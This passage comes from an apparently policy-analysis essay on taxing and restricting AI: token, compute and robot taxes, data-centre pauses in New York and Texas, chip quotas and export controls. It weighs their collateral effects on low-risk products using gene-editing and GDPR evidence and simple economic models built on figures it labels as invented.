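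A much higher rate would have more effect, but Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity could send computing to places with lower taxes, including other countries. Training is probably the easiest work to move, because no user is waiting for a response. If so, an electricity tax might do least to slow the training of frontier models, which is the work that people worried about catastrophe most want to slow.

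Senator Ron Wyden would instead put a "low single-digit" tax on the gross receipts of American data-centre operators, meaning everything they take in before subtracting their costs. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) published his plan in August, and by late November he had turned it into a draft bill with the support of Warren and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Wyden was due to become the committee's chairman in 2027.

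The August plan predicts that the companies behind the data-centre boom would bear most of the tax. That may be true while computing power is scarce, because operators are probably already charging about as much as customers will pay. Over several years, though, the tax would lower returns, so companies would build fewer data centres, and the shortage would raise prices for everyone who rents computing power. Customers such as image-generation start-ups would then pay a good part of a tax that Congress had aimed at some of the world's richest companies.

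### Tokens

The most detailed proposal of 2026 is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill that would tax AI to pay for public jobs. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it in the U.S. House on 6 August. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill would tax companies that develop foundation models, modify them or sell access to them, but it excludes some research and non-profit uses.

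A covered company would pay the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process and 3% of what it earns from AI services, including certain dealings with related companies. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, counting people who have given up looking because they think there is no work.

Calling the bill a token tax is slightly misleading, because many developers would simply pay 3% of their AI revenue. If a company sells all its tokens at market value, both rates apply to the same money, so the 3% revenue sum is larger than the 2% token sum. The token sum is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue, which could happen to a developer whose chatbot serves mostly free users.

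Casar told the New York Times that he included both measures so that companies couldn't avoid the tax by redefining a token. In the interview, reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), he also accepted that the tax would slow the use of AI. He wants to remove the incentive to automate jobs and give workers time to adjust. When the interviewer said that many economists would rather tax corporate profits, he replied that profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas AI sales should grow along with the job losses he fears.

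Others have supported the general idea. The AI Daily Brief's podcast episode *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) lists the investor Mark Cuban and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those proposing token taxes. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay 10%.

A tax set as a percentage of the price would raise the price of every model by the same proportion, but a fixed tax per token would raise the price of cheap models proportionally more. For example, a tax of $0.50 per million tokens would add 2.5% to the price of a large model whose output costs $20 per million tokens, and 714% to the price of a small model whose output costs $0.07 (both prices are invented but plausible). A shop that uses the small model to sort product photos might stop using it, while a bank that uses the large one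 to write software would hardly notice the tax.

A fixed charge adds proportionally less to the price of expensive models, which tend to be the most capable, so it is the wrong way round for anyone worried about catastrophe. It also adds a larger percentage as prices fall. If the $20 model's price dropped to $2, the same 50 cents would add 25%. An AI Daily Brief newsletter claims that token prices have recently fallen about 200-fold a year. That figure seems very high, but even with a much slower fall, a fixed charge would soon add a large percentage to the price. The House bill avoids this problem by setting its taxes as percentages of the price.

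Tokens are also an inconsistent unit. Irwin and colleagues point out that two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and that translating it changes the number again. With a fixed charge per token, people would pay more for the same answer in some languages than in others. They therefore want the tax to be a percentage of the bill, with different rates for different families of models.

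The inconsistency is worse for images. An image generator that works by removing noise may process tokens only when it reads the user's request. For a 70-token request, the 50-cent charge comes to less than one hundredth of a cent. The charge would be about fourteen times as much for a chatbot that builds a similar image out of 1,000 tokens. Both charges are too small to deter anyone from making a sexual deepfake.

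A developer that charged customers for tokens would pay a token tax, but a robot maker that trained a model and ran it on board its machines might pay nothing, because no tokens would be sold. The House bill covers part of this gap with a rule on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rep. Greg Casar's office says a company that used such a model to cut workforce costs would owe the tax.

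A warehouse that replaced its packers with robots running a downloaded model might therefore have to pay. But nobody sold the tokens those robots used, so officials would have to estimate their value. They would also have to decide whether the wage bill fell because of the robots or because sales were poor that year. A company whose robots did work that nobody had done before would apparently owe nothing, which makes sense if the aim is to protect existing jobs.

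A token tax could also drive business abroad. The AI Daily Brief's newsletter argues that if only American providers pay, their customers will buy from foreign ones. Irwin and colleagues propose collecting the tax where people use the tokens, wherever the data centre is. That would remove much of the incentive to switch, if the government could make foreign sellers pay.

### Robots, robotaxis and automation

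Taxes that name robots reach them most directly. One example is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would make companies hand over stock, as the first section described. It defines advanced robotics as mechanical systems that use AI to work at least partly independently "for commercial or industrial applications". That clearly covers robotaxis but arguably not military drones, although autonomous weapons are the robots most likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

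Two other provisions could slow robots even if the tax itself didn't. The bill adds together the revenue of companies under common control, so a small robotics firm could pass the $200 million threshold because of its parent's sales. The bill would also force companies to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Reason reports that the separated companies could not share finance or staff with non-AI companies, or enter joint ventures with them. Self-driving cars have depended on these arrangements. Alphabet, Google's parent company, supported Waymo through years of losses, and Waymo puts its equipment into vehicles that other companies build.

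A cash tax on robots would work more simply. Ramzanali lists a tax on the gross receipts of robot businesses and a separate robotaxi tax. If a city charged $1 on a $20 robotaxi ride and the company passed all of it on, the fare would rise by 5%, no matter how little computing the ride used. The tax wouldn't affect image generators. Someone who wants to protect drivers' jobs could reasonably prefer this to a compute tax, but it would slow almost none of the AI that worries people concerned about catastrophe.

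Other proposals tax the employer who buys the machine. A report by Sanders recommends ending full deductions for equipment and adding excise taxes on technology that automates work, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes. The Tax Foundation also notes that some proposals single out new tools such as LLMs, while others cover all automation. A tax on all automation would apply even to a welding arm that has no AI in it.

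Ramzanali also includes taxes on layoffs. These target the harm more directly, because an employer pays for dismissing people rather than for owning a machine. But many of the workers who lose work to automation aren't employed by the company that automates. Waymo doesn't dismiss taxi drivers, because the drivers it competes with work for other companies or for themselves. A magazine that stops commissioning freelance illustrators doesn't lay anybody off. A layoff tax would therefore affect warehouse robots much more than robotaxis or image generators.

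Governments have tried so few of these taxes that there is very little evidence on how they work in practice. The closest case is South Korea, which reduced a tax credit for companies that invest in automation, and this worked like a small tax on machinery. If a credit covers 5% of a $1 million machine, for example, the company pays $950,000. Halving the credit raises that to $975,000, about 2.6% more.

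Faivre and Cen cite an evaluation of the Korean credit, which suggested that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. The evaluation concerns ordinary investment by companies that buy machines, so it is most relevant to factory and warehouse robots. It is little help in predicting how a tax would affect an image generator that an employee uses through a monthly subscription.

### Why taxes on inputs accumulate

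A tax can grow as it passes through several companies. Suppose each company in a chain owes 3% on its sales and passes the whole tax on. A data centre sells $100 of computing to a model developer for $103. The developer adds $100 of its own work and charges 3% on the total of $203, which makes its price $209.09. A robot maker buys the model, adds another $100 of work and charges 3% on $309.09, so its customer pays $318.36.

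The three companies owed $18.36 in tax on $300 of work, or about 6.1%. That is about twice the official 3% rate, mainly because the government taxed the data centre's $100 of work three times, the developer's twice and the robot maker's once. Tax on the earlier companies' tax added only 36 cents. A single company that owned the data centre, developed the model and built the robot would have owed 3% once, or $9.

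The accumulation therefore favours large companies that do everything themselves. Tesla designs chips, trains models and builds cars, whereas a robotics start-up may have to buy nearly everything from others. Many of the companies that can do most of the work in-house also develop frontier models, or belong to the same group as a company that does. A tax that their critics supported could therefore protect them from smaller competitors. The House bill reduces this advantage by counting some transactions between related companies, and Wyden's plan promises rules against avoidance.

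A value-added tax also solves the problem, because each company charges the tax on its sales but gets back the tax it paid to its suppliers. In the example, the government would collect $9 however many companies took part. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) also proposes keeping the tax off inputs, by distinguishing AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce other things.

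This objection depends on what the tax is for. A government that only wants revenue has good reason to avoid taxing inputs, because it can raise the same money in less disruptive ways. But if the input itself causes harm, taxing it can be the right policy. A tax on coal makes steel more expensive, and few economists would call that a mistake if the price of coal didn't already include the damage from burning it. The same argument would justify a tax on frontier training if that training carried a risk of catastrophe.

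### Estimating the slowdown

A rough formula shows which products a tax would slow most:

fall in use = tax rate × taxed input's share of cost × pass-through × price sensitivity

Price sensitivity is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. The first three terms give the rise in the product's price, and the last shows how strongly buyers respond. The table applies the formula to a 20% compute tax and to a 5% tax on robot sales and robotaxi rides, both with full pass-through. The cost shares and sensitivities are invented. The compute tax here falls on all the computing a product uses, including computing on board a car or robot.

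| | Computing's share of cost | Price sensitivity | Fall under a 20% compute tax | Fall under a 5% robot tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot** | 0.5 | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| **Image generator** | 0.4 | 2 | 16% | 0% |
| **Frontier developer** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1% | 0% |
| **Robotaxi** | 0.05 | 2 | 2% | 10% |
| **Warehouse robot** | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.6% | 7.5% |

In these examples, the compute tax has little effect on robots, because most of a robot's cost is metal, motors and labour. It affects the image generator most, because computing is a large part of the cost of a picture and many customers could use a stock photograph instead. The robot tax has a large effect on robots even though its rate is a quarter of the compute tax's, because it applies to the robot's whole price.

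The frontier developer's row in the table matters most to anyone worried about catastrophe. The developer's computing costs rise as much as the chatbot's, but the table is based on the assumption that it cuts back very little because it is determined to stay ahead of its rivals. Under that assumption, the tax slows robotaxis twice as much as frontier model development. Frontier development would slow more than robotaxis only if the developer's sensitivity were above 0.2.

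A tax might slow frontier development, because a developer with a fixed budget has to buy less when prices rise, however much it wants to win. If it spends $1 billion on computing and the price goes up by 20%, it gets about 17% less computing. But a developer with eager investors may raise more money instead. The effect probably differs between companies and changes with the mood of investors, so a tax could slow frontier development a good deal in one year and hardly at all in another.

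Real cost shares would improve these estimates, but it is also uncertain how much of a tax companies would pass on to buyers. Irwin and colleagues say economists still need to model this for a token tax. If a robotaxi company absorbed a tax to keep its fares down, passengers would take as many rides as before, but the company would have less money for new cars and research. The technology might then arrive later, even though the formula would show no fall in use.

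The formula also works only for modest price changes. For the small model whose price rose by 714%, a sensitivity of 1 would imply that use falls by more than 100%, which is impossible. In reality, many users would stop, and others would switch to a model they could run on their own computers. Even a modest tax gives companies a reason to use less computing, so its effect on use may shrink after a few years.

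## What have broad restrictions done to low-risk products?

A restriction can unintentionally slow a low-risk product by making a shared input scarce, such as chips or electricity for data centres. Its legal definitions may also cover the product by accident, or it may impose a fixed cost, such as a legal review, that is minor for a large company but too high for a small one. Most restrictions on AI are too recent for anyone to have measured these side effects, so the evidence below comes partly from privacy law and plant breeding.

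### Limits on data centres

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to halt the construction of large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order lasts up to a year and applies to centres that use 50 megawatts or more (Reuters, 2026, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*). The state's environmental department will issue no discretionary permits for these centres unless it already considers the application complete. The halt ends once officials have written standards for the centres' environmental effects, energy use and water use (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). New York's legislature had already passed a wider bill that covered centres above 20 megawatts, but had not yet sent it to Hochul. Maine's governor vetoed a similar freeze in April, and dozens of other legislatures have proposals to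 limit data centres' effects on power bills and the environment.

Texas followed on 3 August, when Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre waiting for a grid connection and to approve no more until they had finished. Developers must disclose their financing, ownership, and expected use of power and water, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Large users had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The highest demand the Texas grid has ever met is 91 gigawatts, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026). Much of what developers requested will probably never be built.

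The Texas pause is much broader than New York's. It applies equally to AI, cryptocurrency and ordinary cloud storage, and it has no minimum size for projects in the queue, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A centre meant to store hospital records has to wait along with one meant to train a frontier model.

This breadth is reasonable given both governors' concerns about electricity bills, water and the reliability of the grid. A megawatt used to train a warehouse robot strains the grid as much as a megawatt used for a chatbot. The collateral slowdown would mostly affect companies elsewhere. If fewer data centres in Texas made computing more expensive across the country, a robot maker renting chips in Oregon would pay more even though it had not raised electricity bills in Texas.

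There is no good evidence yet that either pause has slowed a robotics, self-driving or image company. Existing data centres are still running, so a pause mainly reduces the computing power available in a few years. Customers can also rent computing power from another state. The data-centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's order would probably push investment elsewhere. That is plausible, although a company opposed to the order would be expected to say it. If the investment simply moves, the order will hardly slow any AI product. Cobler (2026) reports in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy watchers doubt the Texas audits will do much to curb growth either.

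If the pauses did create a shortage, it would probably affect small companies first. Suppose a robotics start-up needs 500 chips, each drawing one kilowatt including cooling. The total is half a megawatt, a hundredth of New York's limit, so the start-up could still build its own small computer room. But it would more likely rent the chips in a large data centre, which the order does cover. When space runs out, customers with long contracts keep their chips, while those who rent by the month have to pay whatever the operator asks.

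The Texas process also favours companies with a lot of money. Developers had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to enter the first round of grid studies, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $5 million for a 100-megawatt project. Under draft rules that the regulator may soften, a developer who withdrew would get back only 20% of what remained after the utility's costs were deducted, which is at most $1 million for a project of that size.

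According to National Law Review, the pause may not apply to developers who generate their own power and never connect to ERCOT's grid, or to those in about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. These exceptions make sense for protecting the grid, but they could weaken data-centre pauses as a way to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because frontier developers and their partners are among the companies best able to afford a private power station. A small cloud company that rents chips to robotics start-ups may have to wait for the grid.

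### A quota on chips

A government could restrict computing power more directly by capping the number of AI chips made each year. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses this as one way to slow AI until safety work catches up, but calls it a "crude" quota and doesn't recommend it.

The quota's main weakness is that the government can't choose who gets the chips, which go to whoever pays the most. The table shows how this might work with four invented buyers. Without a quota, manufacturers make 100 chips and sell them at $20,000 each. The government then sets a quota of 70.

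| Buyer | Chips wanted | Most it would pay per chip | Chips bought without the quota | Chips bought with the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | 60 | $60,000 | 60 | 60 |
| **Image-generator company** | 20 | $35,000 | 20 | 10 |
| **Robot maker** | 10 | $30,000 | 10 | 0 |
| **University laboratory** | 10 | $20,000 | 10 | 0 |

The quota cuts the supply of AI chips by 30% and the price rises to $35,000 per chip, but the frontier developer still buys all 60 of its chips. It pays $900,000 more for them, and would have to buy fewer if its budget were fixed. The robot maker and the university drop out first because they can't outbid it. Over several years, a tight enough quota would limit frontier training too, because there would be too few chips even for the richest buyer, but by then it might have priced out nearly everybody else.

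Sastry and colleagues list other drawbacks. A quota would probably reduce chipmakers' profits, so some very powerful companies would lobby against it for as long as it lasted. It would also discourage investment in chip factories, which take years and many billions of dollars to build. If the government later decided that AI was safe enough to speed up, it might have to wait years for new factories.

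The paper also describes a "compute reserve", which would avoid some of these problems. A government or group of governments would buy most or all of the most advanced AI chips at the market price, then decide how quickly to release them. Chipmakers would keep their sales and their reason to build factories. In one example, the reserve fills half of every order and holds back the rest for at least six months. It could lend the stored chips for graphics work or less risky AI projects, perhaps including the robot maker's.

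This would reduce the collateral slowdown, but officials would have to decide which projects were less risky, and every company would have a reason to call its own project less risky. Sastry and colleagues also warn that the reserve would be expensive, that it would probably raise chip prices by adding to demand, and that its chips would lose value as newer ones appeared. They doubt whether anyone should have so much power over the pace of a whole technology.

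They do recommend leaving consumer hardware out of controls on computing power as far as possible. The United States had recently found this difficult.

### The gaming card that became a controlled chip

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow the development of AI for military use. The original rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. The second condition was reasonable because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. It also meant the rule did not cover ordinary gaming cards, since a gamer needs only one. Nvidia then designed chips for China that kept the fast arithmetic but had slower connections, so they were legal to sell.

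The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by dropping the condition about connections. The new rule restricted any chip that exceeded a threshold for total performance or for "performance density", its performance relative to its size. The Bureau added the density threshold to prevent further workarounds.

The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, exceeded the first threshold of 4,800. The rule scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each number it operates on. The RTX 4090 can perform about 660 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 5,280. Nvidia told investors in October 2023 that the rule covered the card, along with its data-centre chips.

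The government had foreseen the problem, and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced an exemption for chips in consumer applications and a simpler procedure for some others. The exporter notifies the Bureau, which decides within 25 days whether the sale can go ahead or needs a full licence. According to a law firm's summary, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, some chips not meant for data centres qualify for this procedure. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the procedure as a route for consumer-grade chips with AI capabilities.

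To keep selling in China, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D there at the end of December 2023, with about 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090 and a score of about 4,700. The collateral slowdown was mild. Chinese gamers lost some performance and had to wait a couple of months, while gamers in most other countries noticed nothing.

The effect on gaming cards may not have been entirely collateral. Press reports from late 2023 described Chinese workshops taking RTX 4090 cards apart and rebuilding them to fit AI servers. If the harm to be prevented is military use of AI, a gaming card that can become a server part contributes to it, though much less than a data-centre chip.

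An April 2024 amendment kept the notification procedure but moved exports that need no notice into a separate exception. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export some much faster data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The limit that covered a gaming card in 2023 therefore outlasted the strict policy on some of the chips it was written for.

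Robots could face the same problem. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer built into humanoid robots and other machines, would score roughly 4,100 based on its advertised speed, so a successor only 20% faster would pass 4,800. A fixed performance limit meant for data centres will cover more robots and cars every few years unless somebody raises it or exempts them.

Nvidia's easy remedy doesn't work as well for companies whose products fall under a legal definition of "artificial intelligence". A chip designer can get below a limit by switching off a tenth of a chip, but a robot maker has no similar adjustment that would take its robot outside the definition. It has to persuade lawmakers to change the definition, which can take a very long time.

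### Gene-edited crops

The European Union's treatment of gene editing shows how long broad restrictions can affect low-risk products. To prevent harm to health and the environment, its 2001 law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) requires a risk assessment and official approval before anyone can grow or sell them. The law exempts older mutation methods that have a long safety record. Since the middle of the twentieth century, plant breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause many random mutations, and then kept the plants they like.

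Gene editing, which became common in the 2010s, lets a breeder change a chosen piece of a plant's DNA, often without adding DNA from another species. In July 2018, in a case brought by the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such newer methods are GMOs and aren't covered by the exemption. A wheat plant with one deliberate change therefore needs full approval, even if it has the same useful mutation as an exempt plant with thousands of random changes.

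The court was interpreting a law written before these methods existed. It had a reason to be cautious, because the exemption rested on decades of experience and nobody had that much experience with gene editing. But as a result, how strictly officials treated a plant depended on the method used to produce it, whatever its traits.

In July 2023 the European Commission proposed splitting gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding would be exempt from most GMO rules. Plants with more extensive changes would still need approval. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the reform in December 2025. They kept plants edited to tolerate herbicides out of the lighter category because the worry is how farmers would use them, not how breeders made them.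 Most of the new rules are due to apply two years after the law takes effect, so breeders can't expect to benefit before 2028, about ten years after the ruling.

It's hard to say how many crops Europe lost in the meantime. Few companies were applying to grow GMOs there even before 2018, and nobody can count the varieties that breeders never tried to develop.

An AI law can make the same mistake if it chooses which products to cover by the method they use. Suppose a law requires approval for every product that contains a neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI. A warehouse robot that learned from examples to recognise boxes would need approval, while one that used hand-written rules for the same task would not, even if it dropped more boxes on people. A robot's weight, speed and test performance matter much more for accidents than the method it uses.

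Europe's solution is harder to copy for AI. Regulators can count the changes in a plant's DNA, and a seed's properties stay roughly the same after it is sold. But a robot's maker can replace its AI model overnight, and a customer may give the robot a job that nobody assessed. A low-risk category for AI would have to deal with updates and new uses. Europe's treatment of herbicide-tolerant plants is a useful precedent because it takes account of what people are likely to do with a product.

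### Privacy law and the missing apps

The best-known measurement of how a broad rule affects small developers concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies to anyone, anywhere, who processes the personal data of people in the EU. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. A developer may have to rewrite its privacy policy, pay for legal advice, appoint a data protection officer and ask users for consent. Many of these tasks cost about the same whether a product has a thousand users or a million.

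Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million Android apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. No complete catalogue existed, so they started from a partial list and repeatedly added the "similar apps" that Google suggested, until the only additions were newly launched apps. Then they checked every app once a quarter. This method often missed an app in its first few months, which could have made the number of recent launches look too low. To correct for this, they compared groups of apps at the same age, such as by counting only those they had found within two quarters of launch.

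The number of available apps fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to about 1.9 million a year later. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. The lost apps had few users and accounted for only about 3% of total use.

The fall in new apps is more worrying. After the law took effect, 47% fewer apps entered the store each quarter, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. If developers could predict success, they would have dropped only the apps that were going to fail. Janßen and colleagues conclude that developers can barely predict it, so a cost that discourages half of all attempts also prevents nearly half of the hits.

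They then used a model of how willingly people switch between apps to estimate the long-run loss to consumers. The loss was 32% of the value that people get from apps, or 17.5% if developers are assumed to be able to predict, a little, which apps will succeed. Both estimates are large, but the gap between them shows how heavily the result depends on that assumption.

Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group, because the law affected apps almost everywhere. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did between 38% and 50% of apps by developers in each of six distant countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues take these similar rates as a sign that the law had effects worldwide, but we would also expect them if something other than the law had removed the apps.

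Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, think that Google removed many of the apps. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support more recent versions of Android, and according to Kollnig and Binns it then removed outdated and low-quality apps on a larger scale than ever before. They point out that more than 100,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March, almost two months before the law took effect. The total on Apple's store, where Google has no influence, barely changed during the quarter in which the law took effect.

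Janßen and colleagues had already considered Google's policy changes and concluded that these came too early or too late to explain the jump. Kollnig and Binns reply that Janßen's team overlooked this particular clean-up. Janßen and colleagues also point out that apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as those that didn't. But Google was also acting against apps that mishandled personal data, so this fits both explanations, as does their finding that the missing apps had received few updates.

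The figure for departures is therefore probably too high an estimate of the law's effect. The figure for new apps is more convincing, because entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, which a clear-out by Google can't explain. But entry on both stores began to fall before May 2018, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Developers may have been preparing for the law, which they had known about for two years, or the market may have been filling up.

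The researchers also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey is more direct evidence that the law deterred some developers, although it leaves out anyone who had stopped making apps.

The estimated losses do not account for the benefits of privacy, which was the purpose of the law. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend. Weighted by use, the share fell further, from 57% to 47%. Someone who values privacy highly might think this was worth a smaller choice of apps. From the point of view of privacy, the law also succeeded when an app shut down because it could no longer sell its users' locations.

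Image generators are more like these apps than robots are. A few people can build an image-editing tool on someone else's model in weeks, and they can't know whether anyone will want it. The following example compares three invented companies under a hypothetical law that requires a $200,000 safety assessment for every AI product.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Assessment as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
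| **New image-editing tool** | $150,000 | 133% |
| **Warehouse-robot maker** | $20 million | 1% |
| **Large technology company** | $100 billion | 0.0002% |

A $200,000 compliance cost would stop the image tool from launching. The robot maker would pay it, because $200,000 is small compared with the cost of designing a robot and building a factory. It would matter even less to a robotaxi company. The GDPR study is therefore a poor guide to how compliance costs would affect self-driving cars, but a better guide to how they would affect software that small teams build on existing models.

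Even there the comparison is imperfect, because the GDPR also reduced developers' revenue. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. An assessment fee alone would not reduce revenue, so it might discourage fewer launches than the study implies.

Losing the image tool counts as collateral slowdown if lawmakers wrote the rule to prevent a catastrophe, because the rule would block a harmless product and add almost no safety. The loss is less clearly collateral if they wrote it to prevent sexual deepfakes, since some of the small tools that never launched would have been made to produce them.

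## When is a broad tax or restriction still justified?

A broad policy can be worth having even if it slows some harmless products. This depends mainly on how much a higher price reduces harmful uses compared with harmless ones. It also depends on how harmless those products really are, because robots and image generators might indirectly speed up more dangerous AI.

### The best single rate

Suppose a government wants to prevent a catastrophe with a flat tax on each hour of computing, as in the first section's example. This time the ideal tax, equal to the expected harm, is $10 an hour for LLMs and nothing for robots (these figures and the ones below are invented). Any single rate is wrong for at least one of them.

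The cost of each mistake depends on how strongly people respond to the price. Suppose LLM use falls by 3 million hours for each dollar of tax, and the government charges $6 an hour, which is $4 too low. People then use 12 million hours that they would have given up at the right price. The full cost of each of these hours, including the harm, exceeds its benefit by up to $4, or $2 on average, so the total loss is $24 million. For robots, the same tax is $6 too high. If robot use falls by 1 million hours for each dollar, the tax eliminates 6 million useful hours at an average loss of $3, for a total of $18 million.

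Each loss is half of b(t − h)², where t is the tax, h is the harm per hour and b is the responsiveness, meaning the hours of use that disappear for each dollar of tax. Adding up the uses gives:

total loss = ½ × sum of b(t − h)²

A slightly higher tax reduces the loss on LLMs and increases the loss on robots. The best rate is the one at which these two changes cancel out:

best single rate = sum of (b × h) ÷ sum of b

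This is an average of the harms, weighted toward the more responsive uses. The rule comes from *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond, 1973), which covers how much to charge for a congested facility when some users cause more congestion than others. The next table applies the rule to two cases, with losses measured relative to a perfectly targeted tax.

| | LLMs respond more (b is 3 for LLMs, 1 for robots) | Robots respond more (b is 1 for LLMs, 3 for robots) |
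|---|---|---|
| **Best single rate** | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| **Loss with no tax** | $150 million | $50 million |
| **Loss at the best single rate** | $37.5 million | $37.5 million |
| **Share of the possible gain captured** | 75% | 25% |
| **Loss with $10 on everything** | $50 million | $150 million |

In the first case, a broad tax is a good substitute for a targeted one. Even a $10 tax on everything achieves two-thirds of the possible gain. In the second case, the best broad tax achieves little, and a $10 tax on everything does three times as much damage as no tax. A single rate is better than no tax only if it is less than twice the best single rate, so the limit is $15 in the first case and $5 in the second.

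This weakens the case for using a compute tax to prevent catastrophe, because frontier developers may not respond much to prices. In the earlier example of a 20% compute tax, image generators' use fell by 16% and frontier development by 1%. Responsiveness here is measured in hours of computing rather than percentages, so the size of each industry also matters. If frontier developers used ten times as much computing as image generators, they would give up 10 hours for every 16 that image generators gave up. The best single rate would then be 38% of the harm from frontier development, and it would capture 38% of the possible gain. In the more extreme case of the previous section's chip quota, the frontier developer bought just as many chips at the higher price. Its responsiveness was zero, so the best single rate was also zero if the other buyers were harmless.

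A broad tax works much better when the products it covers cause similar amounts of harm. Robots might score $0 for catastrophe but $6 for lost jobs. If LLMs scored $10 for lost jobs and robots were still three times as responsive to the tax, the best single rate would be $7 and would capture 94% of the possible gain. A broad tax on these products could therefore be close to ideal for protecting jobs even if it did little to prevent catastrophe.

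A broad tax can also be better if companies can easily avoid a targeted one. In the first case in the table, a perfect $10 tax on LLMs alone would save $150 million. If a quarter of LLM use escaped it, perhaps because companies described their products as something else, the saving would fall to about $112 million, the same as from a broad tax that nobody could avoid. In the second case, three-quarters of LLM use would have to escape before the broad tax was as good. In both cases, perfect targeting saves an extra $37.5 million, so it isn't worth doing if it costs more than that to run.

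### Queues and imperfect measures

Diamond's simple rule assumes that each user cares about the price but not about how much everyone else uses. If users also care about congestion, the best charge can be lower. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of course notes on Diamond's paper, gives an example with two drivers. One responds to the toll, and the other cares only about how empty the road is. A toll keeps the first driver off the road, which attracts the second, and the best toll is zero even though the drivers harm each other.

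Something similar could happen with AI if developers had to queue for data-centre space or a grid connection. A tax might cause robot makers and image companies to leave the queue. A frontier developer that was sensitive to delays but not to the tax could then expand faster than before. Diamond found that the charge should be lower when the users who do the most harm are insensitive to price and sensitive to congestion.

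Governments can often improve on a flat rate by taxing a trait that tends to go with the harm. In *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018) showed how to judge such a tax. They plot each product's harm against the taxed trait and draw the best-fitting straight line. Under certain conditions, this line gives the best tax for each product. The share of the variation in harm that the line explains, known as R², is also the share of the benefit of perfect targeting that the tax achieves. Products whose sales respond more to price count for more in fitting the line, as in Diamond's rule. The method also covers regulations that raise a product's effective price without taxing it.

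Their main example is fuel-economy rules for cars. These rules treat two models with the same fuel consumption alike, even if owners typically drive one of them twice as far before scrapping it. Lifetime carbon emissions therefore vary a great deal among cars with the same rating, and the rules achieve only about a quarter to a third of the benefit of a policy that also accounted for lifetime mileage. But a crude measure can work well, as Jacobsen and colleagues found when they studied an older, less accurate laboratory test of fuel economy. Rules based on that test still achieved more than 95% of the possible benefit.

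These percentages aren't comparable with the 75% and 25% in the table, because Jacobsen and colleagues start from a flat tax set at the average harm, while the table starts from no tax. The method would also be hard to apply to catastrophic AI, because nobody has a reliable figure for the catastrophic harm of an hour of computing, whereas researchers can estimate a car's emissions from its mileage. The method might be more useful for accidents or electricity bills, where measurements exist.

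### Slowing everything until the danger is clearer

If nobody knows yet which uses of AI are dangerous, there may be a reason to adopt all of them slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied this argument with a mathematical model in which every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster strikes at a random time and does damage in every industry using the technology. Some of these industries will by then be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

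As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. An industry should therefore wait until the extra output it would gain now exceeds:

yearly chance of a disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if that happens

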